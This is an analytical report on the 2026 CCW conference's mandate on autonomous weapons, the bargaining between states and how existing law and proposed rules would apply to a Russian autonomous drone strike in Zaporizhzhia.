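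Docherty, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Those two treaties show that drafting does not have to take five years. They are less useful for predicting how quickly the United States and Russia would agree to one, because neither country joined either treaty.

The United States said publicly that autonomous weapons need "control and human judgment", but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. During the week of the conference, it said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over these weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. In October, a State Department spokesman had declined to comment on Schialer's proposal.

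Diplomats privately told the Guardian that, of the two main opponents, American delegates were looking for a way to reach consensus and the Russians were not. Løvold, however, describes both countries as "chipping away" at the text. Both accounts could be accurate, because a delegation can want an agreement and still try to weaken it.

### Russia

Russia opposed negotiations most openly. In September its delegate wanted a new mandate for the expert group but said that the group "should remain a forum for discussions". He also said that discussing the subject in any other international forum would be "counterproductive". Russia therefore accepted no forum in which states could negotiate a treaty.

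Russia mainly argued that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. That would let Russia judge its own compliance.

In the general debate, the delegate also argued that the CCW could balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests" as long as it decided by consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, he accused some countries and campaigners of using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify banning weapons. He did not say which concerns he meant. The New York Times had published its report on the deaths in Zaporizhzhia about two weeks earlier.

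Unnamed diplomats were harsher about Russia's conduct in November, telling the Guardian that Russia had been deliberately filibustering and was not working in good faith. Bot Mutiny found no Russian response in the newspaper's report.

Løvold reported that other delegates had heard that the head of the Russian delegation lacked instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This account is second-hand, and the claim could have been a bargaining tactic. But whether to negotiate had been the main question before the conference for months, so if the instructions were missing, Moscow had most likely chosen not to give them.

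Advocacy groups told the Associated Press that Russia, like the United States, wanted more freedom to develop autonomous weapons, according to ABC News. Russia's delegates did not give this as a reason for their position, but it would be consistent with their stance on human control and with Russia's reported use of autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia.

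## What did the conference decide, and how did it get there?

Before dawn on Saturday 21 November 2026, the parties to the CCW gave their expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they left open whether the instrument will be binding. A clear majority had supported a binding protocol at the start of the week, but supporters of a treaty gave up most of that demand in one night.

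### The decision

The terms are in the conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, the instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons, and how states should carry them out. The group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether states need to codify the law (write down rules that already bind them) or develop it further (add new rules).

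The group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. In 2027 its sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair will brief the parties' annual meeting on 10–12 November. The group's report is due at the 2028 annual meeting. In it, the group must recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, a question governments put off in November 2026.

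However, nothing forces them to answer it. The group and the annual meeting both decide by consensus, so a state that opposes a protocol can block the recommendation in the group's report or reject it at the meeting.

The decision refers to a binding protocol as something the parties might adopt later, and both 日本時事新聞 and Løvold quote the reference. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article for the technology site The Next Web, instead relayed a report by Politico that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The reference commits nobody, but supporters of a treaty can cite it in 2028.

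The parties also formally endorsed the elements in the September report, which only the expert group had approved until then. They estimated the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700 and created one full-time post in the office that supports the convention.

Reports differ on when the conference ended. 日本時事新聞 gives Friday 20 November, the last scheduled day, while NPR reported that negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The dates probably differ because the delegates worked through the night to finish Friday's business.

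### The fight over observers

The dispute began the week before the conference, at the parties' annual meetings on 12 and 13 November under the protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines. Russia refused to accept the agenda, the rules of procedure or the plan of work unless the others limited when observers could speak. Løvold reported that both meetings ended without an agenda.

Russia's terms limited all observers to a single late speaking slot, which any party could end by complaining, but Russia was mainly targeting the EU. The EU has attended as an observer since the first review conference in 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia's complaint therefore had some basis, although the war is relevant to meetings about mines and unexploded shells.

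Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, said Russia's terms amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Britain objected to giving observers a late slot because it "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States, the other main opponent of a treaty, also objected to Russia's conditions, as did Panama.

The best argument came from Germany and other EU members, who said that letting one delegation end the whole segment would "upend the powers" of the conference president. A chair can normally call a single speaker to order, but under Russia's terms, one state's complaint about an EU speech would also have kept the Red Cross from speaking.

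Diplomats failed to find a compromise over the weekend. When the conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda there too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Russia probably started the dispute because it cared about the EU's speeches themselves, not to stop a treaty on autonomous weapons, although the timing fits that motive. It had objected to observers since at least 2023, and had just done so at two meetings unrelated to autonomous weapons. The dispute still helped Russia in the treaty talks, because it used up time and moved the bargaining out of public view.

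### Behind closed doors

The parties got round the deadlock by meeting informally, as they had in 2023 and 2024. An informal meeting needs no agenda, so Russia had no agenda to block. But Russia, which had asked for observers to speak last, also kept observers, including the EU, out of sessions, Stanciuc wrote.

According to 日本時事新聞, the formal conference's final document records that the parties adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure, could not agree on the opening part of a final declaration, and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. That review is the purpose of a review conference. The document does not name the countries that objected or give their reasons.

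Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office had recently argued that consensus in the CCW had shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement", as Løvold reported before the conference. The informal sessions let delegates talk without first agreeing on procedure, but did not remove the veto over the result.

### How the text changed

The conference started from Elmer Schialer's proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold gives the fullest account of what happened next. His judgements favour a treaty, but the wording he quotes was shown on a screen to the delegates, many of whom could have corrected him.

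| Time | Verb | What states would write | What supporters of a treaty gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" | Settled wording on every main point |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", with new rules "where appropriate" | A protocol mainly about new rules |
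| Friday night | Not reported | A "protocol" | Little or nothing in legal force |
| Later that night | Not reported | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumably a protocol | The certainty of a protocol |
| Later still | Not reported | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any guarantee of binding rules |
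| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | Negotiations, and any promise of bans or limits |

On Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that at least one delegation has not accepted. None had been dropped yet, but all were open to change again. The alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the phrase from the expert group's 2023 mandate, so a state that preferred it was in effect asking the group to carry on as before.

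The delegates also argued about the purpose of the new text. By Thursday they had a heavily qualified sentence under which it would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This argument was as important as the one over legal force, because a protocol that only repeated existing law would be binding but would give armies no new duties.

The "framework protocol" appeared on Friday afternoon. The CCW is already a framework treaty that leaves the detail to its protocols, and Løvold writes that nobody really seemed to know how a framework protocol would fit inside it. It may have appealed to both sides because supporters could have called it a treaty and opponents could have pointed out how little it required.

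The return from "framework protocol" to plain "protocol" did not change the text's legal force, since both would have been binding, though Løvold counts it among the majority's concessions. The majority conceded on legal force in the next drafts, which mixed binding and non-binding parts. France had asked for a "hybrid document" of this kind, according to Stanciuc, and Germany had backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. So the text was moving toward the French and German position as well as toward that of the United States and Russia.

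A hybrid would still have guaranteed some binding rules. At about two in the morning the supporters gave up that guarantee too, in a draft that called on states to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the draft contained neither.

Løvold attributes the failure to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". That refusal explains the last change to the draft, but the most important change came earlier. As Løvold also points out, the draft on the screen at two o'clock was no longer a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even if Russia had accepted every word of it, the resulting instrument could have been a voluntary declaration.

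The final changes made it harder for supporters of new bans to get them discussed. In a working paper for the conference, the Red Cross had asked negotiators to add two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. If the reference to prohibitions had stayed in, supporters of these bans could have insisted that the mandate required the group to discuss prohibitions. Under the final text, they must first persuade every other party that the law needs developing at all.

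According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The expert group's mandate ended with this conference, so without a decision the CCW would have had no group working on autonomous weapons in 2027. Russia had much less to lose from that, since it considers existing law sufficient. This gave Russia the stronger bargaining position as the night went on, although each of the other states had the same veto.

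### What "elaborate" means

Diplomats ordinarily use "elaborate" to mean drafting a text in detail and "negotiate" to mean bargaining over commitments. The two overlap almost completely in practice, because a group that works by consensus has to bargain over every sentence it drafts. Treaty law does not separate them either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, defines a "negotiating State" as one that took part in drawing up and adopting a treaty's text.

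A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can still produce a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on the criminal use of information technology, and it adopted the finished treaty in December 2024. The expert group's mandate is less specific, however, because it calls for "an instrument" rather than a convention.

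Talks on an "instrument" can still produce a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's members told a group of experts to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they adopted it as Protocol V. The precedent is only moderately encouraging, because those experts had a mandate to negotiate and were not asking any army to give up a weapon.

So the change of verb was mainly political. A government that agrees to negotiate accepts that there is something to agree on, and its diplomats need authority to bargain. The head of Russia's delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no such authority. With "elaborate", Russia could take part in the drafting and still maintain that it had never agreed to negotiate. It could use that argument in 2028 against anyone who presented the text as a finished treaty.

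The CCW's previous review conference, in December 2021, had also set a discouraging precedent. The parties told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations document (2022). Stop Killer Robots called that mandate ambiguous and "shockingly short" of what was needed, and no treaty negotiations followed.

### What the new mandate adds

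The task has changed more than the verb. The wording of the 2023 mandate comes from a meeting report of the United Nations (2025).

| Decided | Verb | What the group had to produce | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate" | "Possible measures" | 10 days in 2022 |
| November 2023 | "Further consider and formulate" | "A set of elements of an instrument" | 10 days a year, 2024–2026 |
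| November 2026 | "Elaborate" | "An instrument" | 10 days a year, 2027–2028 |

The 2023 mandate asked the group only for elements of an instrument "and other possible measures". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch speech on the website Netherlands and You, called that mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The group now has to use the elements to write the instrument itself.

Drafting a single document is new. Diplomats had been discussing options for regulation since 2014, so NPR understated the result when it reported that they had agreed "to start discussing options."

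Like the 2023 mandate, the new one leaves the instrument's legal force open, but it requires the group to consider the question and report a recommendation by a fixed date. Of all the changes, this one probably helps supporters of a treaty most.

The group has only 20 days of meetings, however, a third fewer than the previous group needed to agree on the elements. Starting from an agreed definition should save time, but the new group also has to settle the most disputed elements, which the previous group could not settle and left out.

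The mandate specifies the instrument's subject as the humanitarian law that applies to autonomous weapons and the means of carrying it out, so Løvold's description of the instrument as having "no clear content" is too harsh. But supporters of a treaty have no assurance of anything more than a document that restates existing law and adds some advice on testing and training, because that would be enough to satisfy the mandate.

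### The American and Russian reasons

In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding text would be best, according to a summary in 日本時事新聞, because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

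The United States was right that ratification can be slow, since it took until 2009 to ratify the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons. But its timetable undermined the argument that a non-binding text would be faster. The paper proposed a first version of that text by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031, while Schialer's plan would have produced a draft protocol by 2028. States could also have followed that draft voluntarily before it became law.

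The argument about revision is more balanced. Software changes faster than treaties do, but a text that is easy to change is also easy to weaken. A government can also drop a voluntary commitment when a war begins, which is when civilians would need it.

On the last night, Russia reportedly objected to particular words, and the only reason Løvold gives is the missing instructions. The objections are consistent with Russia's September position. Objecting to "prohibitions and restrictions" was still strange in this forum, because the CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

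### A step forward or a failure?

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, was among the few governments to praise the result publicly. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". The ministry based this on the agreement to begin drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating the use" of autonomous weapons. The drafting is a real advance, but "regulating" overstates the mandate, because the delegates had just removed all mention of restrictions from it.

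Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, was more guarded. ABC News reported that she spoke of a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function. The evidence for the second point is mixed, because the same conference had been unable to adopt an agenda.

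The Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. In a statement on 21 November it regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, 日本時事新聞 reported. Its reason was that AI had been shown to be able to act beyond the control of the people who build and use it. It again called for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. But it said the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal.

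Campaigners were more critical. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology and that delay put civilians at risk. One campaigner told NPR the deal was a "nothing burger". Beatrice Fihn said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News. Fihn founded Lex International, where Løvold works, so the two are not independent of each other.

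Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that states had "agreed it is sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Experts first met in 2014, so 2027 will be the fourteenth year of talks, but "just talk" is not entirely fair because the group now has to produce a text. In a separate statement that Løvold quotes, Tegmark called the deal "an empty agreement" and blamed the consensus rule.

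His colleague Anna Hehir told NPR that autonomous weapons were likely to spread during the two years because, unlike nuclear weapons, they are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. Cheap drones and widely available computer modules make this plausible. A treaty between states would only partly solve the problem, since criminals would not join it, but governments could agree to control what they sell.

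Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the outcome a "damp squib" that put the CCW's viability in question. Some supporters of a treaty had already begun to look outside the convention.

### Collapse or compromise?

The parties adopted no agenda and did not carry out the review they had come for, so "collapse", the word in Bot Mutiny's headlines, describes the formal conference quite well. It does not describe the talks on autonomous weapons, which kept their expert group and ended with an agreed text, a budget and dates for the next session.

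The mandate is better described as a compromise, since the opponents gave something up too. The United States had wanted a five-year mandate and a text that was non-binding from the outset, but it accepted a two-year mandate that leaves open whether the text will be binding. Russia had wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, but accepted that it would draft an instrument. Løvold's conclusion that the two countries "got what they had sought" is therefore an exaggeration, particularly for the United States.

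But the compromise was very uneven. The supporters kept their 2028 deadline and a mention of a possible protocol, but lost the commitment to a protocol, the word "negotiate", the reference to prohibitions and a third of the meeting days in Schialer's plan. The Americans got the ten days a year they had proposed. The group must agree on its recommendation by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can again refuse in 2028 what it refused in November.

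## Would existing law or the proposed rules have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone?

Existing law covered the drone, and the attack was probably illegal, because nobody has identified a military use of the petrol station. The September report's elements would have added little. The Red Cross's proposed treaty would clearly have prohibited the strike, mainly by limiting what autonomous weapons may attack. But any new protocol would apply to Russian forces only if Russia accepted it.

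### Was the petrol station a lawful target?

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. An attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. All other objects are civilian.

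A battle tank or a military radar contributes to military action by its nature. A petrol station sells fuel to anyone, so it could become a lawful target only through the way an army used it or planned to use it. If Ukrainian army vehicles regularly refuelled there, Russia could argue that the station was a lawful target. If Russia was unsure, it had to presume that the station was civilian.

The case for attacking the propane tanks alone is weaker still. Most army trucks and armoured vehicles run on diesel, while petrol stations sell propane mainly for cars. The developers may have chosen the propane tanks because setting one on fire could destroy the whole station. In that case, the attack was lawful only if the station was a military objective.

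Russia had been attacking petrol stations in several regions, which makes it less likely that its crews had evidence about each station. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, argues that armies may not classify whole categories of such objects as targets in advance, because their use can change quickly. A drone trained to attack "propane tanks" applies that kind of advance classification, and its camera cannot show who buys the gas.

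### What the law required before launch

According to the ICRC, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. On this view, the people who plan and launch the attack must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC accepts that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. But if the attack began only when the software picked a tank, the legal duties would start after people had lost control of the drone.

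Even if the station was a lawful target, the crew had to consider what the drone might hit on the way. The law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The ICRC says that using a weapon one cannot understand or predict is like "blind firing". According to Meduza, Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. One crash does not prove that the drones often hit buildings, but if those tests showed that they did, launching another one past an apartment block was probably indiscriminate.

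The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The planners had to take into account the people at the station and in the nearby building, the likely effects of a propane fire, and foreseeable indirect harm, which might include ambulances running out of fuel. The rule concerns what the planners should have expected, so the number of people who died does not settle whether the attack broke it.

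Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, such as checking the target, choosing a weapon that limits civilian harm and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The investigators found no antenna, so the Russian crew probably could not have called this drone back. That alone was not illegal, since nobody can call back an artillery shell either. But the ICRC argues that a weapon's autonomy does not excuse an army from taking precautions that another available weapon would have allowed.

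A piloted Molniya would have let someone see the wall and the people below it. Russia could make a serious argument that Ukrainian jamming made a piloted attack impossible, but it was reportedly also testing a fibre-optic Molniya, which radio jamming cannot stop. If that version was available to the crew and could reach the station, the law may have required them to use it.

### The duty to review new weapons

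Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops or adopts a weapon, so Russia could not avoid a review by calling the drone experimental.

The ICRC also considers a new review necessary when a modification changes how a weapon works. Replacing a Molniya's pilot with software that picks its own targets is clearly such a change. Reviewers would have needed to know how often the software mistook other things for propane tanks, how well the drone avoided tall buildings, and what it did when it found no tank. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, and there is no public evidence that it carried out a review.

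The September report also calls for legal reviews, but Russia is already required to conduct them. The call may not add much for states outside Additional Protocol I either. Türkiye, which is not a party, told the expert group that each state would conduct reviews "in accordance with its own obligations", according to the UN transcript. Stop Killer Robots had asked in March for the draft's whole section on reviews and testing to become the basis for binding rules.

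### Who could be held responsible?

Campaigners and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for the worry that a machine may kill someone unlawfully without any person having committed a crime. Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as those who might be held responsible for such a killing. Each has a different role in the Zaporizhzhia case.

The commander who ordered the attack is the most obvious suspect. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilians or civilian objects. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew the station was civilian, but would not have to prove what the software did. The same applies to the crew members who programmed the destination.

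The developers would be harder to prosecute. They apparently made propane tanks one of the drone's targets, so they made part of the targeting decision long before the flight. But training software to recognise propane tanks is not in itself a crime, and a prosecutor would need evidence that the developers knew how the army would use the software.

Additional Protocol I makes Russia responsible for everything its armed forces do. If the attack was unlawful, Russia broke the law even if nobody identifies the crew.

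If the station was a lawful target and the commander knew that these drones often crashed, launching one into a city could be an indiscriminate attack, which humanitarian law prohibits. Even so, the commander might not have committed a crime that the International Criminal Court could try. The court generally requires proof of intent and knowledge, and the Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Unreliable rockets create the same problem, but autonomous weapons could make it more common, because more of the harm would come from errors that nobody intended.

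Even a strong case might never reach court. European states have agreed to set up a special tribunal for Russia's aggression against Ukraine, but as Slugger O'Toole points out, it covers senior leaders and the decision to invade, not the people who launch drones.

### Did a person or the drone select the target?

Existing law applies to the strike whether a person or the drone selected the target. The proposed rules cover only autonomous weapons, so whether they would apply depends on which of the two selected it. The crew chose the petrol station and, if the investigators are right, left the software to choose an object there.

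According to the UN transcript, the expert group's chair had distinguished weapons that choose targets within a category, which count as autonomous, from attacks on a "specific group of targets" that the planners have chosen. Russia could argue that the tanks at one petrol station are a specific group. But the crew had apparently not picked out any particular tanks, and the software was searching for propane tanks in general. If the drone had drifted off course and found a tank behind a restaurant, it would probably have attacked it, based on Ukrainian officials' description. A weapon limited to a known group would not have done so.

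The September definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a Molniya that could search for any tank in view was an autonomous weapon even if the crew sent it to a place with only one tank. The drone therefore probably falls within the definition.

Older guided weapons also steer themselves, and some pick their own targets. The main difference is how much a person has decided before the weapon strikes.

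| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the weapon determines | Selects its own target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided bomb | Coordinates | How to reach them | No |
| Laser-guided bomb | A spot, marked with a laser | How to reach it | No |
| Molniya with last-stage lock-on | An object on the video screen | How to follow and hit it | No |
| Zaporizhzhia Molniya | A petrol station and a kind of object | Which object to hit | Yes, at one site |
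| Sensor-fused anti-vehicle munition | An area and a kind of vehicle | Which vehicle to hit | Yes |
| Landmine | Where to place it | Who or what sets it off | Yes, in the ICRC's view |

Cruise missiles have long navigated by comparing the ground below them with stored images, so the Molniya's navigation is not new in principle. But a planner chooses the particular building a cruise missile will strike, while the Molniya's crew left the final choice of target open.

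The ICRC worries about autonomous weapons because their users do not know what they will strike, or exactly where and when. The crew in Zaporizhzhia intended the drone to strike within the grounds of a petrol station, and could estimate when it would strike from the length of the flight. In that respect, the strike was closer to an ordinary missile attack than to the reported test near Bakhmut, where drones searched an area for anything to destroy.

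The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions already allows some weapons to make this kind of limited choice under strict conditions. It exempts some that have fewer than ten submunitions, the small bombs that a larger one releases. Each submunition must be able to find and hit a single object, and must have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature.

### What the September report would have changed

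The rules proposed in the September report would ban autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. That ban would probably not cover this Molniya, since an army could use the same drone against an armoured vehicle in an empty field. The rules would also ban using a weapon when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. That ban might have covered the strike, but only if the drone was too unreliable to fly over a city, which is also the test under existing law. The proposed ban on attacking civilian objects also repeats existing law.

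Russia could easily have claimed to meet the requirement for "control and human judgment." It could say that its crew exercised both by choosing the station and programming the route.

Some of the provisions that negotiators cut would have been more useful. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer refers to design and development, or to explainability and traceability. The reference to design would have been relevant because developers made propane tanks a target at that stage, before any crew chose a petrol station. Traceability would have helped investigators reconstruct what the drone detected before it hit the wall.

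The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group, called on states to restrict these weapons to "military objects", but that limit had been deleted by July 2026. This earlier deletion is the most relevant because the limit, though not binding, was the draft's only provision that plainly ruled out programming a drone to attack propane tanks at a petrol station.

### What the Red Cross would ban

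The Red Cross's proposed treaty would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and strictly limit all others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording for the ban on targeting people and for a limit on the objects that autonomous weapons may attack.

| Proposed rule | Would the strike have broken it? |
|---|---|
| No weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain | Unclear |
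| No weapons that target people | No, on the published evidence |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Yes |
| Limits on duration and area | Probably not |
| Limits on the number of attacks | No, each drone strikes once |
| Use only where no civilians are present | Yes |
| A person able to supervise and deactivate the weapon where feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Probably |

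The ban on targeting people would cover weapons triggered by a person's presence or whose "target profile" represents people. A target profile is the pattern a weapon searches for, such as the shape of a vehicle. The Molniya's known profile was a propane tank, so the ban would not have applied even though the drone killed three people. The ban would apply to the drones in the Bakhmut test, if the account of that test is accurate.

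Ukrainian officials said the drone's code listed types of object "including" propane tanks, but the full list is not public. If it also includes people, the drone would break the ban whatever its crew sent it to attack, because the proposed wording covers how a weapon is designed as well as how an army uses it.

Whether the Molniya counts as unpredictable depends on how negotiators write that ban. The ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons that keep learning after launch, and there is no evidence that the Molniya did. But the ICRC's summary of the proposed treaty also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples. A ban on all of those would cover the Molniya. Whether a narrower ban covered it would depend on its test results, and Russia could claim that a drone looking for one kind of object at one address was predictable enough.

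Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would give a much clearer answer. This limit would allow autonomous attacks on missiles, radars, warships and battle tanks, but not on a propane tank at a petrol station, even if soldiers filled up there every day. The Red Cross wants this limit because the use of a civilian object can change between launch and impact. Its working paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes.

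The limit would also make a case easier to prove. Under existing law, a prosecutor must find out how Ukraine used the station and what the Russian commander knew about it. Under the Red Cross rule, a drone programmed to attack propane tanks would be strong evidence of a violation.

But armies would have to give up some attacks that are lawful today. If a Ukrainian unit really did depend on a petrol station, Russia could attack the station with a piloted drone but not an autonomous one. States facing heavy jamming, possibly including Ukraine, may consider this too great a loss.

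### Can autonomy make strikes more precise?

Russia told other governments in September that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, according to the UN transcript. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a Spanish version of the New York Times investigation, also says that some experts consider such weapons safer.

The argument is plausible. A piloted drone that loses its signal may crash anywhere, while an autonomous one can continue to its target. Fatigue and fear don't affect software as they do a human pilot. Software that recognises a particular object can also let an army use a smaller explosive than it would need when firing at rough coordinates.

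But an accurate strike can still hit an unlawful target. A propane tank looks the same on camera whether the station serves soldiers or only local drivers. Better recognition software would have made the Molniya more likely to hit the tank, which could have caused a larger fire at a busy petrol station.

The argument is strongest for the uses that the ICRC would still allow. According to the ICRC, armies now use autonomous weapons mostly against things like incoming missiles, usually with no civilians nearby and a person able to intervene. An approaching missile is a military target throughout its flight and may leave a defender only seconds to react, whereas a petrol station is not always a military target and does not call for a reaction within seconds.

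### Would a treaty matter if Russia ignored it?

Russia already has a legal duty not to attack civilians, and a UN commission has found that its drone crews in Kherson committed crimes against humanity. Russia would probably not join a strict protocol on autonomous weapons, or obey it if it did. Small Wars Journal similarly objects that adversaries could ignore a total ban, and recommends international standards for testing and accountability instead, though Russia could ignore those too.

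Supporters of a treaty can answer that it would affect other countries even if Russia stayed out. A widely accepted ban can stigmatize a weapon, so fewer governments buy it and fewer companies make it. The ICRC points to the large fall in mine casualties since the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, even though some major military powers never joined it.

The landmine treaty also shows how a stigma can weaken. Le Poidevin reported in March 2026 that European countries had recently withdrawn from it because of threats from Russia. Governments may give up a ban when they feel threatened and think they need the weapon, and Russia's neighbours have the most reason to want autonomous drones.

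A treaty might also make it harder for Russia to get parts, but export restrictions have a poor record so far. The Insider reported that markings on the Nvidia module from the Russian cruise missile dated it to March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted exports to Russia. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

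A ban on transferring autonomous weapons would not automatically cover a small computer that students and robot makers also buy. Governments would need separate controls on resellers, and could introduce them without waiting for a treaty. These could make the drones more expensive or slower to build, but are unlikely to stop production, because the computers are cheap and easy to ship.

The case for a treaty is therefore stronger for countries that have not yet built such weapons than for Russia. A treaty might also help hold Russia to account later, if investigators could prove what its drones were designed to do.

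### Can wreckage prove that a drone was autonomous?

An examination would need to establish that no person controlled the drone and that its software could choose a target. A convincing one would go roughly like this:

1. Examiners look for an antenna, a modem or a fibre-optic cable, and compare the wreckage with recordings of radio signals from the flight.
2. They copy the computer's memory in front of independent witnesses, so that nobody can later claim that Ukraine altered it.
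3. They find out which objects the software can recognise and what it does next. Drawing a box around a tank on a pilot's screen is assistance, while steering into the tank without approval is autonomy.
4. They run the software on recorded or simulated video to see what it attacks and what it ignores.
5. They look for a log of what the drone detected in its last seconds.

Ukrainian officials have described the first step and part of the third. An outside laboratory could do the rest with a working module from one of the intact drones. It would also have to show that the fatal drone ran the same software, because two drones that look identical may behave differently. According to Small Wars Journal, a software update can greatly expand a weapon's capabilities within a week.

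Under the September definition, the examiners would have to prove only what the drone could do, not that it selected anything on 6 July. A criminal trial might still depend on what it did that day, for example if the defence claimed that the drone had malfunctioned before it began looking for a target.

The same definition would make peacetime inspections very difficult. A piloted drone with a camera and a powerful computer could become autonomous with new software, and an inspector who looked only at the hardware could not detect the change. Armies would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors read their code, and Türkiye has already said that the September report must not require states to share it.

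Russia could also make future wreckage much less useful by encrypting the computers or fitting them with better self-destruct devices. A rule requiring drones to keep a readable log would help investigators, but armies would have a good military reason to resist it, because the enemy could read the log of any one-way drone that failed to explode.

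## Could a treaty be made without the states that blocked it?

Yes, governments that want rules on autonomous weapons can write a treaty among themselves. States have made three weapons treaties this way since 1997, against the wishes of the main military powers. But such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, and no government appears to have started one since the conference ended. The alternative is a protocol inside the CCW, which either country can still block.

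### The steps inside the CCW

The expert group has until the parties' annual meeting in 2028 to write an instrument and recommend its legal form. For that instrument to become a protocol, governments must complete six steps.

| Step | Earliest date | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The expert group agrees how to run its sessions | March 2027 | Yes |
| It agrees the text of an instrument | 2028 | Yes |
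| It recommends making the text a protocol | 2028 | Yes |
| The annual meeting accepts the recommendation | Late 2028 | Yes |
| The parties adopt the protocol | Late 2028 | Yes, by custom |
| Twenty states accept it, and it takes effect six months later | 2029 | No |

The last step took three years for Protocol V, so a protocol adopted in 2028 might not bind anyone until about 2031.

At any of these points, an opponent can say that the text needs more work instead of refusing outright. The 2028 meeting would then probably give the group another mandate, as the parties did in 2021, 2023 and 2026.

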